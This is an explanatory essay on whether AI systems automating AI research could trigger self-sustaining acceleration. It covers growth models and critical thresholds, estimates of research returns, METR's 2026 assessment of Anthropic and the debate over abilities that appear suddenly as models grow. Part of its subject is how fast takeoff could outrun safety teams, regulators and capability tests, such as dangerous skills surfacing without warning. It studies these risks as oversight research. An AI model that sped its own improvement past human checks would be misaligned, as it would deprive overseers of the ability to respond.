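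If λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.3, or about 1.23, so the next doubling takes 81% as long. If the first takes a year, the infinite series of doublings takes 5.3 years in total. If the exponents are swapped, so that λ = 0.5 and β = 0.8, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last, and the tenth takes six and a half years. Progress below this threshold continues at a falling percentage rate, unlike an epidemic with a reproduction number below one, which dies out.

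Ord and Forethought use the letter r for different quantities. Ord's r is the exponent of A after the substitution, which is 1 + λ − β. Forethought's r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles, which is λ/β in Jones's notation. Both equal one when λ = β, but otherwise they usually differ. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, Ord's r is 1.3 and Forethought's is 1.6. An r of 4 is quite possible on Forethought's definition, but Ord's r is always less than two.

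Software progress below the threshold can still be fast enough to concern a safety team. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 as Forethought defines it, and software first doubles in a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software improves about thirtyfold in under a year.

Ord points out that if A is efficiency, the equation describes a growing number of equally clever researchers, which he calls a labour explosion. He regards this as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But the substitution L = CA assumes that research needs only AI labour, whereas real AI research also needs computing power for experiments and, at present, people.

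### Adding up the loops

Cunningham and colleagues deal with these complications by breaking the process into links and measuring each with an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Their basic model has two loops. In one, existing software makes further improvements easier or harder to find. In the other, better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI finds more improvements. They multiply the elasticities along each loop to get its strength, then add the two strengths. If the total exceeds one, progress accelerates even with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

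For example, suppose that a 1% gain in software efficiency makes AI 1.5% more capable, and that a 1% gain in capability makes AI find improvements 0.5% faster. The loop through capabilities then has a strength of 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If the direct loop contributes 0.4, the total is 1.15 and progress accelerates. If a shortage of chips for experiments reduces the 0.5 to 0.3, the total drops to 0.85 and progress slows. In Jones's equation with only AI labour, the direct loop has a strength of 1 − β and the loop through capabilities has a strength of λ, so the condition for acceleration is 1 − β + λ > 1, which again simplifies to λ > β.

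The same condition can be expressed as a gain, the size of the change that comes back after one pass through the feedback loop, relative to the original change. Cunningham and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the return to research, λ/β, by the response of capabilities to efficiency and the response of research effort to capabilities. If the return is 1.6 but a 1% improvement in software adds only 0.5% to total research effort, because people and experiments still do much of the work, the gain is 0.8, below the threshold of one. So if r, as Forethought defines it, is above one, fully automated research would pass the threshold, but a laboratory where AI does only part of the work could remain below it. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration puts AI development below the threshold for now.

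Any of these elasticities can change. An AI that improves only part of the training process can produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. For example, training a model might take two stages, each using 50 units of computing power, with AI able to improve only one of them. A tenfold reduction in the computing power for that stage would cut the total from 100 units to 55, and a hundredfold reduction would cut it to 50.5. Efficiency can never double this way, however much the AI improves that stage, because the other stage still uses 50 units.

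The supply of experiments could be a similar bottleneck, though people disagree about how serious. Forethought argues that more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so fixed computers can run more of them, and that small experiments often predict large results. OpenAI forecast some properties of its GPT-4 model from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But Forethought concedes that past researchers may have found easy ideas each time hardware reached a new scale. With hardware fixed, researchers wouldn't reach new scales, and ideas might get harder to find much faster than the historical record suggests. I don't think we can settle this with the growth equation, because β comes from that record.

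AI could also earn money to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop could raise the total feedback above one when the software loop falls short, though more slowly. Acceleration may matter less, however, because the software loop needs only the abilities that AI research uses. AI might improve explosively at optimising code, where it can check its own results, and much more gradually at work that is harder to check.

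### A reproduction number for AI progress

In AI development, a small extra gain reproduces as cases do in an epidemic. Suppose two laboratories follow the same growth equation, but one starts with software 10% more efficient than the other's. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.8, this advantage shrinks to about 1% by the time the follower's software has doubled in efficiency ten times. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, the leader's software is by then more than twice as efficient as the follower's. The leader stays the same number of months ahead in both cases, but the percentage by which software improves each month falls in the first case and rises in the second.

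Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number for such gains:

R = χa/σ

In this formula, a is the boost that a small improvement in AI would give to later research if nothing got in the way, and χ is the fraction of that boost that reaches the next system after testing, training and deployment. The hardness σ measures how quickly further progress becomes more difficult. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above one and fade if it is below, so R = 1 is a critical point in the same sense as k = 1. In Jones's equation, with capability measured as the logarithm of A, R equals λ/β.

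Three groups have reached essentially the same threshold. Their agreement is a useful check on the algebra but weak evidence about AI, because all three assume that research responds to effort and difficulty in much the same way.

Burtsev emphasises that the boundary does not lie at any particular level of intelligence. If a = 3, σ = 2 and χ = 0.5, then R = 0.75. If the laboratory then finds a quicker way to check and use what its AI produces, raising χ to 0.8, R becomes 1.2 and the laboratory crosses the boundary with the same AI. It may still employ many people, while a fully autonomous system whose ideas usually fail in testing could have an R well below one.

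Fast progress also does not show that a laboratory is past the boundary. Doubling its budget may produce twice as many improvements a year, but in Burtsev's basic model the laboratory also runs into harder problems twice as fast, so R stays the same. A laboratory with R just above one may look ordinary, because the growth rate of small gains rises smoothly from zero as R passes one. A rule about the pace of progress, such as Anthropic's threshold for a doubling, therefore does not test whether R is above one.

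The length of a development cycle limits how fast gains can grow, just as the time between neutron generations did in Fermi's pile. However much a laboratory spends, an extra gain can grow by at most a factor of R in each cycle. If R is 1.2 and a cycle lasts six months, the gain takes almost two years to double.

#### Running out of ideas

Progress can also fall back below the boundary. In Burtsev's main model, capability x runs from zero today to a limit of one, set by the current approach to AI. The hardness is 2/(1 − x), so it rises from 2 at the start to 4 halfway and 20 at x = 0.9. As x nears the limit, the hardness grows without bound and R falls towards zero. A breakthrough that raises the limit could start another episode.

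Burtsev places AGI at x = 0.5 and superintelligence at x = 0.8. He sets the pace so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without feedback, which roughly matches expert surveys. The results for different strengths of feedback are below, with the peak values of R calculated from his formula.

| Feedback strength (a) | Peak R | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
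| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose these strengths to illustrate different behaviours, and nobody has measured a, so the dates are not forecasts. At a = 3, R never rises more than 6% above one and drops below it again well before AGI, but AGI still arrives in about half the time. Most of that reduction must come from feedback that would have helped almost as much with R just below one. The model does have a threshold at R = 1, but the arrival date would not change suddenly as stronger feedback pushed R past it.

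#### Several laboratories together

Laboratories learn from one another, so a group of them can be past the boundary even when no single laboratory is past it alone. Suppose an extra gain of 10 units at either of two laboratories produces 7 units at that laboratory in the next cycle and 4 at the other. Each laboratory has an internal reproduction number of 0.7. But if both start with 10 extra units, each has 7 + 4 = 11 in the next cycle, so the pair's reproduction number is 1.1.

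Burtsev compares two illustrative worlds. In one, three secretive laboratories share little and the leader has an internal reproduction number of exactly one. In the other, three open laboratories share a lot, put in 20% less effort and all have internal reproduction numbers below one. The open group reaches AGI slightly sooner and then takes 2.8 years to reach superintelligence, compared with 6.1 for the secretive group. These figures depend on how much sharing Burtsev assumed, but the underlying arithmetic means that a regulator who checked each company separately could find every one of them below the boundary and still miss an acceleration across the industry.

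### Faster than exponential, but not infinite

Past the boundary, the growth equation implies that AI software becomes infinitely efficient by a definite date, a point mathematicians call a singularity. Hardly anyone working on these models expects a literal infinity, but the models might describe a long stretch of growth before something stops it. Ord argues that the singularity is harder to reach than the equation suggests, even as an idealisation.

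Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so any process whose percentage rate keeps rising without limit eventually outgrows every exponential. This need not take it to infinity by a fixed date. If dA/dt = f(A), the time needed to gain a small amount dA is dA/f(A), and the time needed to reach infinity is the sum of all these pieces:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting value to infinity

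When f(A) = A² and A starts at one, t* equals one unit of time. When f(A) = A log A and A starts above one, the sum is infinite, so A stays finite on every date, though it grows as an exponential of an exponential. In Jones's equation f(A) is always a power of A, so any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. Ord shows that this is true of the formula but not of growth in general.

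More importantly, these equations treat feedback as instantaneous, but a laboratory has to finish a better AI before that AI can help with the next one. Suppose each cycle takes one unit of time and adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. The continuous equation with the same f(A) reaches infinity at the end of the first cycle, when the step-by-step version has reached 2. If the generation time is fixed, no finite gain per cycle can produce a singularity, because only finitely many cycles fit before any given date.

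The generation time must therefore shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many cycles to fit into a finite period. Ord calls this the Zeno condition. Cycles of length 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet it because their total is two, whereas the total for cycles of length 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on grows without limit. The gains must also add up to infinity, but this is a much weaker requirement, which a gain of one unit per cycle satisfies. A system that makes small gains in each cycle can therefore reach a singularity if its cycles shorten fast enough, while a system that makes enormous gains can fail to reach one if its cycles don't.

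#### Solomonoff's doublings

Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) describes an early model of this kind. It assumes that the cost of computing halves every four years when human computer scientists do the work, and that the rate of progress is proportional to the size of the computer science community, including artificial members. The equations reach infinity in under five years if a year's spending on AI is initially enough to match the human community. With a tenth of that spending they take about 11 years, and with a hundredth between 21 and 22, so cutting the budget by 99% delays the infinity but does not prevent it. Solomonoff warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations have broken down.

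Ord gives a simpler version, in which AI researchers run on the computers they are improving. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third half a year, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

Suppose no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips. The first four doublings take two years, one year, six months and three months, as before, and every later one also takes three months.

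| Years elapsed | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | – | 512 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 |

The speeds in the two cases are the same for the first three years and nine months. After that, the minimum turns the singularity into exponential growth by a factor of 16 a year. This is still far faster than the initial rate of doubling every two years, which would make computers only eight times as fast after six years.

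Ord thinks the generation time very likely has a minimum. A better way of prompting or connecting existing models might take seconds to try, but better training takes months, and a successor to today's chip-making machines might take decades. The quickest loops affect only a small part of AI development, so he expects them to run out of improvements if nothing else changes. In response to the worry about training time, Forethought argues that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to train faster. For instance, a thirtyfold gain could make a system ten times larger and still cut a two-month training run to about 20 days. This shows how the generation time could fall a long way, though not that it could fall to zero, and Forethought expects physical limits to slow progress eventually.

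If Ord is right, growth would start out exponential, become faster than exponential while AI shortens the cycle, return to exponential at machine speed, and level off as the software approaches a limit. He adds that AI research could be dangerous even without this pattern of growth. A constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of ordinary progress every year, leaving safety researchers and governments a tenth of the time to respond.

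#### What a measurement could show

Whether progress is accelerating can depend on the scale used to measure it. Ord uses the example of Elo ratings in chess, which are logarithms of a player's strength. If a program's rating rises steadily, its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. So "progress in intelligence is accelerating" may be true on one reasonable scale and false on another. The scale for efficiency is less arbitrary, since doubling efficiency lets the same computers do twice as much work. Whether growth reaches infinity in finite time is also less sensitive to the choice of scale, because a quantity and its logarithm go to infinity together. But even an infinity can be harmless, as when the average time between a machine's failures becomes infinite because its reliability has reached 100%.

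A few good measurements also cannot establish where growth is heading. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would be growing faster than exponentially, but it would not reach a singularity even if that pattern continued forever. A loop that is above the boundary today may fall below it next year as ideas get harder to find, and near the boundary, a small error in an estimate can reverse the forecast. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the long training runs that produce new models.

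## How strong the AI research loop is now

Researchers have tried to measure the quantities that determine whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration. The one with the longest record is r, which Forethought defines as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If research is fully automated and the stock of computers is fixed, the threshold for sustained acceleration is r = 1.

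### Returns to software research

*Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates r for five kinds of software. The best data was for Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test the changes they propose. Epoch AI converted each gain in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and used the number of tests to measure research effort. This gave an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 and a 95% interval of about 0.54 to 1.12. At 0.83, each doubling of efficiency takes about 2.3 times as much research as the one before, so an automated workforce that only doubles each time falls slightly behind.

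The other four fields were computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and programs that solve logic and optimisation problems. For these, Epoch AI had only a multi-year average growth rate for efficiency, and it estimated research effort from the number of people publishing papers. It started from a broad guess about r and updated it on what amounted to a single data point. The median came out above one in all four fields, but none of the results was statistically significant. Some of them also measure the wrong thing. The vision figure, for example, measures how much compute it takes to train a system, but the growth equation depends on how much it takes to run an AI researcher.

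These values are high compared with those for other research. For the whole US economy, Epoch AI quotes an earlier estimate of 0.32 and got 0.25 when it repeated the analysis.

Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, builds on Epoch AI's work, starting from an r of about 1.4 for computer vision. Davidson and Houlden raise this figure because better software makes AI cleverer as well as cheaper, and because it leaves out improvements that developers make after a model's main training. They lower it because past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year, while an AI research loop running on a fixed set of computers would not. Their median is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At the bottom of that range each doubling takes nearly six times as much research as the last, and at the top only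 1.2 times as much. The adjustments are judgement calls, so the width of the range mostly reflects how weakly the data constrain r.

Even the simplest method gives very different answers depending on which growth estimates are used. If growth has been steady, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both quantities tripled each year, which gives ln 3/ln 3 = 1. But they also list a newer estimate of tenfold annual efficiency growth, which would make r about 2.1 with the same growth in effort. Another estimate, covering only the main stage of training, has efficiency growing 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones, which would make r 0.83 and 0.37 respectively. The data on effort are also incomplete. Company headcounts do not separate researchers from other staff, and laboratories have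 published almost nothing about what they spend on running AI for research.

In the historical record, it is hard to separate the effect of more researchers from the effect of more computers, because laboratories acquired both at once. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill therefore argue, in the title of their 2025 essay, that the debate "needs experiments". Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could give its teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. That would be expensive, so they also propose using AI agents as the labour, or asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computers, or both.

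### Too many researchers for the computers

We can learn little from the estimates of r about what happens when research labour multiplies but the computers for testing ideas do not. Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. The elasticity is high for a firm that can easily replace workers with machines, because it will buy many more machines per worker when machines get cheaper. It is close to zero for a taxi company, which won't buy a second car for each driver however cheap cars become.

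The table shows how much total research effort rises if labour grows and computing power stays fixed. It uses the standard formula, weights the two inputs equally, and sets today's effort to 1.

| Growth in research labour | Effort at elasticity 2 | Effort at elasticity 1 | Effort at elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 times | 266 | 32 | 1.998 |

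If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is 0.5, research effort never quite doubles, even with infinitely many AI researchers. Any elasticity below one puts a similar ceiling on effort. A feedback loop could therefore start above the critical point and fall below it as labour grew faster than computing power.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they compared each company's ratio of computing power to staff with the relative price of the two. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, and the companies bought far more of it per researcher. Taken at face value,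 the data give an elasticity of about 2.6, which would mean that the two are good substitutes and that limited computing power puts no ceiling on the loop.

Their second version assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models. Those models grew so quickly that a full-scale experiment became more expensive even as chips became cheaper. If researchers could easily do without such experiments, the companies would probably have run far fewer of them per researcher as the price rose. They didn't, so the estimated elasticity is about zero. The two versions use the same companies and years but differ in what they count as one unit of experiment. Which is right depends on whether small experiments reliably predict how large models behave, which the spending data don't show. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

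### Fifteen per cent for each point

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much an improvement in AI raises research productivity now, and how large that effect would have to be for progress to sustain its own acceleration. This approach does not require knowing the whole relationship between labour, computers and progress.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two successive Anthropic models. Across past models, a 1% increase in the computing power used for training was associated with an increase of about 0.065 points. If more efficient software has the same effect as more computing power, gaining one point takes roughly a 15% increase in efficiency. When r is one, 15% more research effort eventually produces that increase, and so one more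 point. The gain is therefore one when each point raises research productivity by 15%.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Studies from early 2025 had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, and one influential study had found that it slowed them down. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers were telling the company that Claude made them about four times as productive. Going from no effect to a fourfold effect over 16 points means a compound rise of about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4), which puts the gain a little under 0.6.

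The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, because people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them. Engineers' work is also only part of research, so total productivity rose by less than theirs did. Both facts make the true gain lower, but 9% is an average over more than a year in which AI became much more useful, and the latest points probably added more than the first. The threshold is also uncertain because it assumes that r equals one. If r were 2.1, as the tenfold estimate of efficiency growth implies, the threshold would fall to about 7% and the 9% would already exceed it.

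Research inputs appear to be changing quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than it did in 2024, a value of r calculated from the older growth rates may no longer apply.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence from inside a laboratory comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for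 free. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks at about twice its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did in that earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

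Other reasonable analyses of the same scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR says it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was and the 1.9 less credible. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's scores are the better guide to real ability and the 1.9 deserves more weight.

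Outsiders can't check this figure with public models alone. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public releases could also be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and an otherwise steady pace. The internal models don't fit that explanation, and including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

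METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the first speed-up in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. They had not expected this so soon, and all of them now forecast that in 2027 a company will be better off with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI.

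The public can't see most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying its confidential details might help competitors move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where they depended on redacted evidence. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not have persuaded a sceptic.

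### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that these findings imply a much larger speed-up for researchers, and that the speed-up could compound quickly. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence. Her argument has four steps.

First, researchers control only part of AI progress. Models improve because developers use more training compute and because better algorithms get more out of it. If each normally supplies half of the progress and compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If algorithms supply two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it AI caused.

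Second, finding better algorithms takes computing power for experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes the two matter equally and have an elasticity of substitution of one, as in the middle column of the table above. Research effort then rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to be four times as productive to make algorithms improve twice as fast, and nine times as productive to make them improve three times as fast.

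Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The human workforce is growing no faster than before, so the help from AI must keep increasing to hold progress at its new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months at that pace, the necessary boost to labour is perhaps tenfold. By this she means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which is worth more than ten researchers who have to coordinate. Anthropic staff informally report a boost of about twelvefold from the company's internal models.

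In the fourth step, better AI speeds up the researchers further, so the next improvement arrives sooner and speeds them up again. Naively extrapolated, this pattern leads to superintelligence within a year.

The first three steps are sensitive to the pace that Cotra starts from. If AI had progressed only 1.4 times as fast, then by the same arithmetic, algorithms would need to have improved 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, and labour to have been only about three times as productive. The second step also assumes that there is no severe shortage of computing power. At an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labour could have made algorithms improve three times as fast. METR's finding could therefore mean either that the elasticity is higher or that something other than labour helped.

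The fourth step doesn't follow from the other three, which are estimates of how much AI helps researchers now. Compounding depends on how much that help grows with each further improvement. In Cotra's third step, progress stays at twice its old pace if the help grows just fast enough to offset easy ideas running out, and it accelerates further only if the help grows faster.

### What AI can do in research by itself

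Anthropic's productivity figures describe people working with AI. Cunningham and colleagues collect mixed evidence about AI working alone. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2025) found that AI-generated research ideas got high ratings compared with human ones. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) found weaknesses both in how LLMs judge what is worth trying and in how they carry it out. In AI companies' own tests, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but seldom solve complex debugging problems.

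Weaknesses of this kind are compatible with METR's findings, because an AI can save researchers a lot of time by writing code and running experiments while people still supply the best ideas. The time people take to come up with ideas then limits the pace of research. If a researcher spends a tenth of the week thinking of what to try, an AI that did everything else instantly would make the researcher ten times as productive, and improving it further at those other tasks would add nothing.

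AI's judgement about research seems to be improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison from April 2026 in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But they point out that benchmark questions differ from the real problems of training a language model, and they would like data on how well AI systems handle those problems on their own.

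### What a doubled pace says about the gain

Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has crossed the company's own policy threshold, which concerns a doubling of the pace of progress. But a gain below one can double the pace. Suppose staff and computing power keep growing at their usual rates, and each unit of progress leads to G further units, where G is the gain. If G is below one, progress settles at 1/(1 − G) times its old pace, the same formula as for the expected size of a chain reaction below the critical point. A gain of 0.5 doubles the pace and then holds it there. A gain of 0.3 makes progress about 1.4 times as fast, and 0.9 makes it ten times as fast. The pace rises without limit only if the gain reaches one.

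Read this way, an AI-driven pace of 1.7 implies a gain of about 0.4. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a gain a little under 0.6, which would eventually make progress 2 to 2.5 times as fast. The two estimates are reasonably close, and both are below the critical point.

However, the formula gives the pace at which progress eventually settles, and Anthropic's pace may not have settled yet. A loop with a gain above one would also pass through a doubled pace while accelerating, so one year's average isn't enough to tell whether the gain is above or below one. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which makes it harder to assume that the pace will level off at double.

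The self-reports from Anthropic weakly support the same conclusion. If Claude's boost to its users went from fourfold in the spring to twelvefold in the autumn, their productivity tripled. At the threshold of 15% per point, that would take about eight points on the index, or about four if labour is only half of research effort. If the models improved by fewer than four points in that time, the gain per point exceeded the threshold. But neither survey measured output, and staff may have had different tasks in mind when they answered.

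In *Updates from METR report*, Forethought's Tom Davidson (2026) considers what METR's findings imply for each link in the loop. He now thinks better models add much more research labour than he had believed. He also thinks this labour adds more to total research effort, because a doubled pace without a matching acceleration in computing power contradicts the strongest claims about bottlenecks. A shortage of experiments could still slow progress later. The last link, from research effort back to better models, seems to him only a little stronger than before. Overall, he finds an intelligence explosion more likely than he did, but writes that it "still could go either way". He also expects full automation to make progress two or three times as fast even if the gain stays below one, and doubts that society could handle that.

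We don't yet have a measurement of how much one more point of capability adds to research. Cunningham and colleagues would like laboratories to run a randomised trial in which some researchers get a more capable model and others keep the old one. Comparing the two groups' output would show directly whether a point adds more than 15% or less.

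## Abilities that appear suddenly as language models grow

Even without a feedback loop, AI could become dangerous abruptly if a larger model had an ability that all smaller ones lacked. Developers test existing models partly to predict what the next one will be able to do. If abilities appear suddenly, every small model could fail a test of, say, hacking skill, and the next larger model could still pass it.

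This worry comes mostly from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). The paper calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and compares its appearance to a phase transition in physics. One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and then did much better than chance. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion.

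Another of their examples shows that a model's failure can be misleading. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing, and its developers thought the model's design or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing at 540 billion parameters, without a major change of design.

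When abilities appear suddenly as language models grow, developers can learn less about a large model by testing small ones. An ability can also appear suddenly while a single model is being trained, which affects whether a developer who tests during training will notice in time to stop. Governments and the public mostly care about how much changes from one month to the next. A change that is sudden with respect to model size, training time or calendar time need not be sudden with respect to the other two.

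### When nearly right counts as wrong

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo describe the fear that larger models might "without warning, acquire undesired mastery over dangerous capabilities". They argue that much of the evidence for sudden abilities comes from how researchers score the models' answers.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose an answer has L tokens, each of which is right with probability p, and the marker gives credit only if they are all right. If the errors are independent, then

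accuracy ≈ p^L.

For a ten-token answer this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Between the first row and the last, accuracy per token rises by about two fifths, while accuracy on whole answers rises more than thirtyfold. Someone who saw only the last column might think the model had suddenly learned the task.

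A short test makes the jump look even sharper. A model that gets each token right half the time will get a ten-token answer right about once in 1,000 attempts, so it will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions. Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models many more arithmetic questions than usual and found that even the smallest did better than chance. When the researchers counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the models improved steadily with size.

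They also found that more than 92% of the abilities listed as emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two measures. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first. When they re-marked LaMDA's answers on several tasks by the probability it gave to the right option, the jumps disappeared. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that this might resolve the concern about unpredictable new abilities.

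The same arithmetic makes a well-known example look less sudden. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of this debate, quotes accuracies on three-digit addition of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. If every answer were four tokens long, the chance of getting each token right would be about 32%, 53% and 95%. That rise is fairly steady, given that the last model is 13 times the size of the one before.

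Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong digits is a poor measure of arithmetic, because a model that answers 2724 when the sum is 9724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They are right that the count is a poor way to judge whether a model is reliable enough to use. But a measure with that flaw can still help forecast an ability, as long as it improves steadily before the ability becomes useful.

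If a dangerous ability behaves like ten-token arithmetic, giving small models partial credit would provide a warning that all-or-nothing marking misses. The jump in usefulness is still real, because some tasks outside the laboratory, such as certain break-ins, fail if one step goes wrong. Evaluators can also give partial credit only on tests they have thought to set.

### Jumps that partial credit does not remove

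Wei and colleagues had already pointed out that all-or-nothing marking could hide gradual improvement, but they considered this an incomplete explanation of the sudden jumps. Berti and colleagues list several tasks where scores still jumped under measures that give partial credit, including translation from French to English and questions about the periodic table.

Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. On some tests, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, scores stayed close to what guessing would give until the model's loss fell below a certain value, which was much the same regardless of model size. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and it falls as training goes on. The jump in performance remained when the researchers measured the probability of the correct choice instead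 of counting right answers.

This suggests watching the loss instead of the number of parameters. A developer who knew the critical value could anticipate the jump during training, though finding that value requires a model that has already passed it. Models with equal loss can also differ greatly in ability. In another experiment that the survey covers, Elhady and colleagues gave two copies of a model with 7 billion parameters further training in Basque, one of them with 20% English mixed in. The two copies ended up predicting Basque text equally well. But the copy that had seen English gained eight points on a set of tests between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other never made a comparable gain. Without English, it had quickly lost the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt.

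Gu and colleagues found a jump with an identifiable cause. They mixed made-up biographies into a large amount of web text and trained models of various sizes on the mixture. When the biographies were too small a share of the mixture, the models memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. The models began to learn the biographies only above a critical share or a critical model size. The jump appeared in the loss, so the choice of scoring method could not have caused it.

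Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity, and training puts it wherever it reduces the loss most. In a small model, all of it goes to ordinary web text. As the model grows, extra capacity for web text helps less and less, until using it for the biographies would reduce the loss more. The model then starts to learn them suddenly, even though the benefit of each use of capacity changes smoothly.

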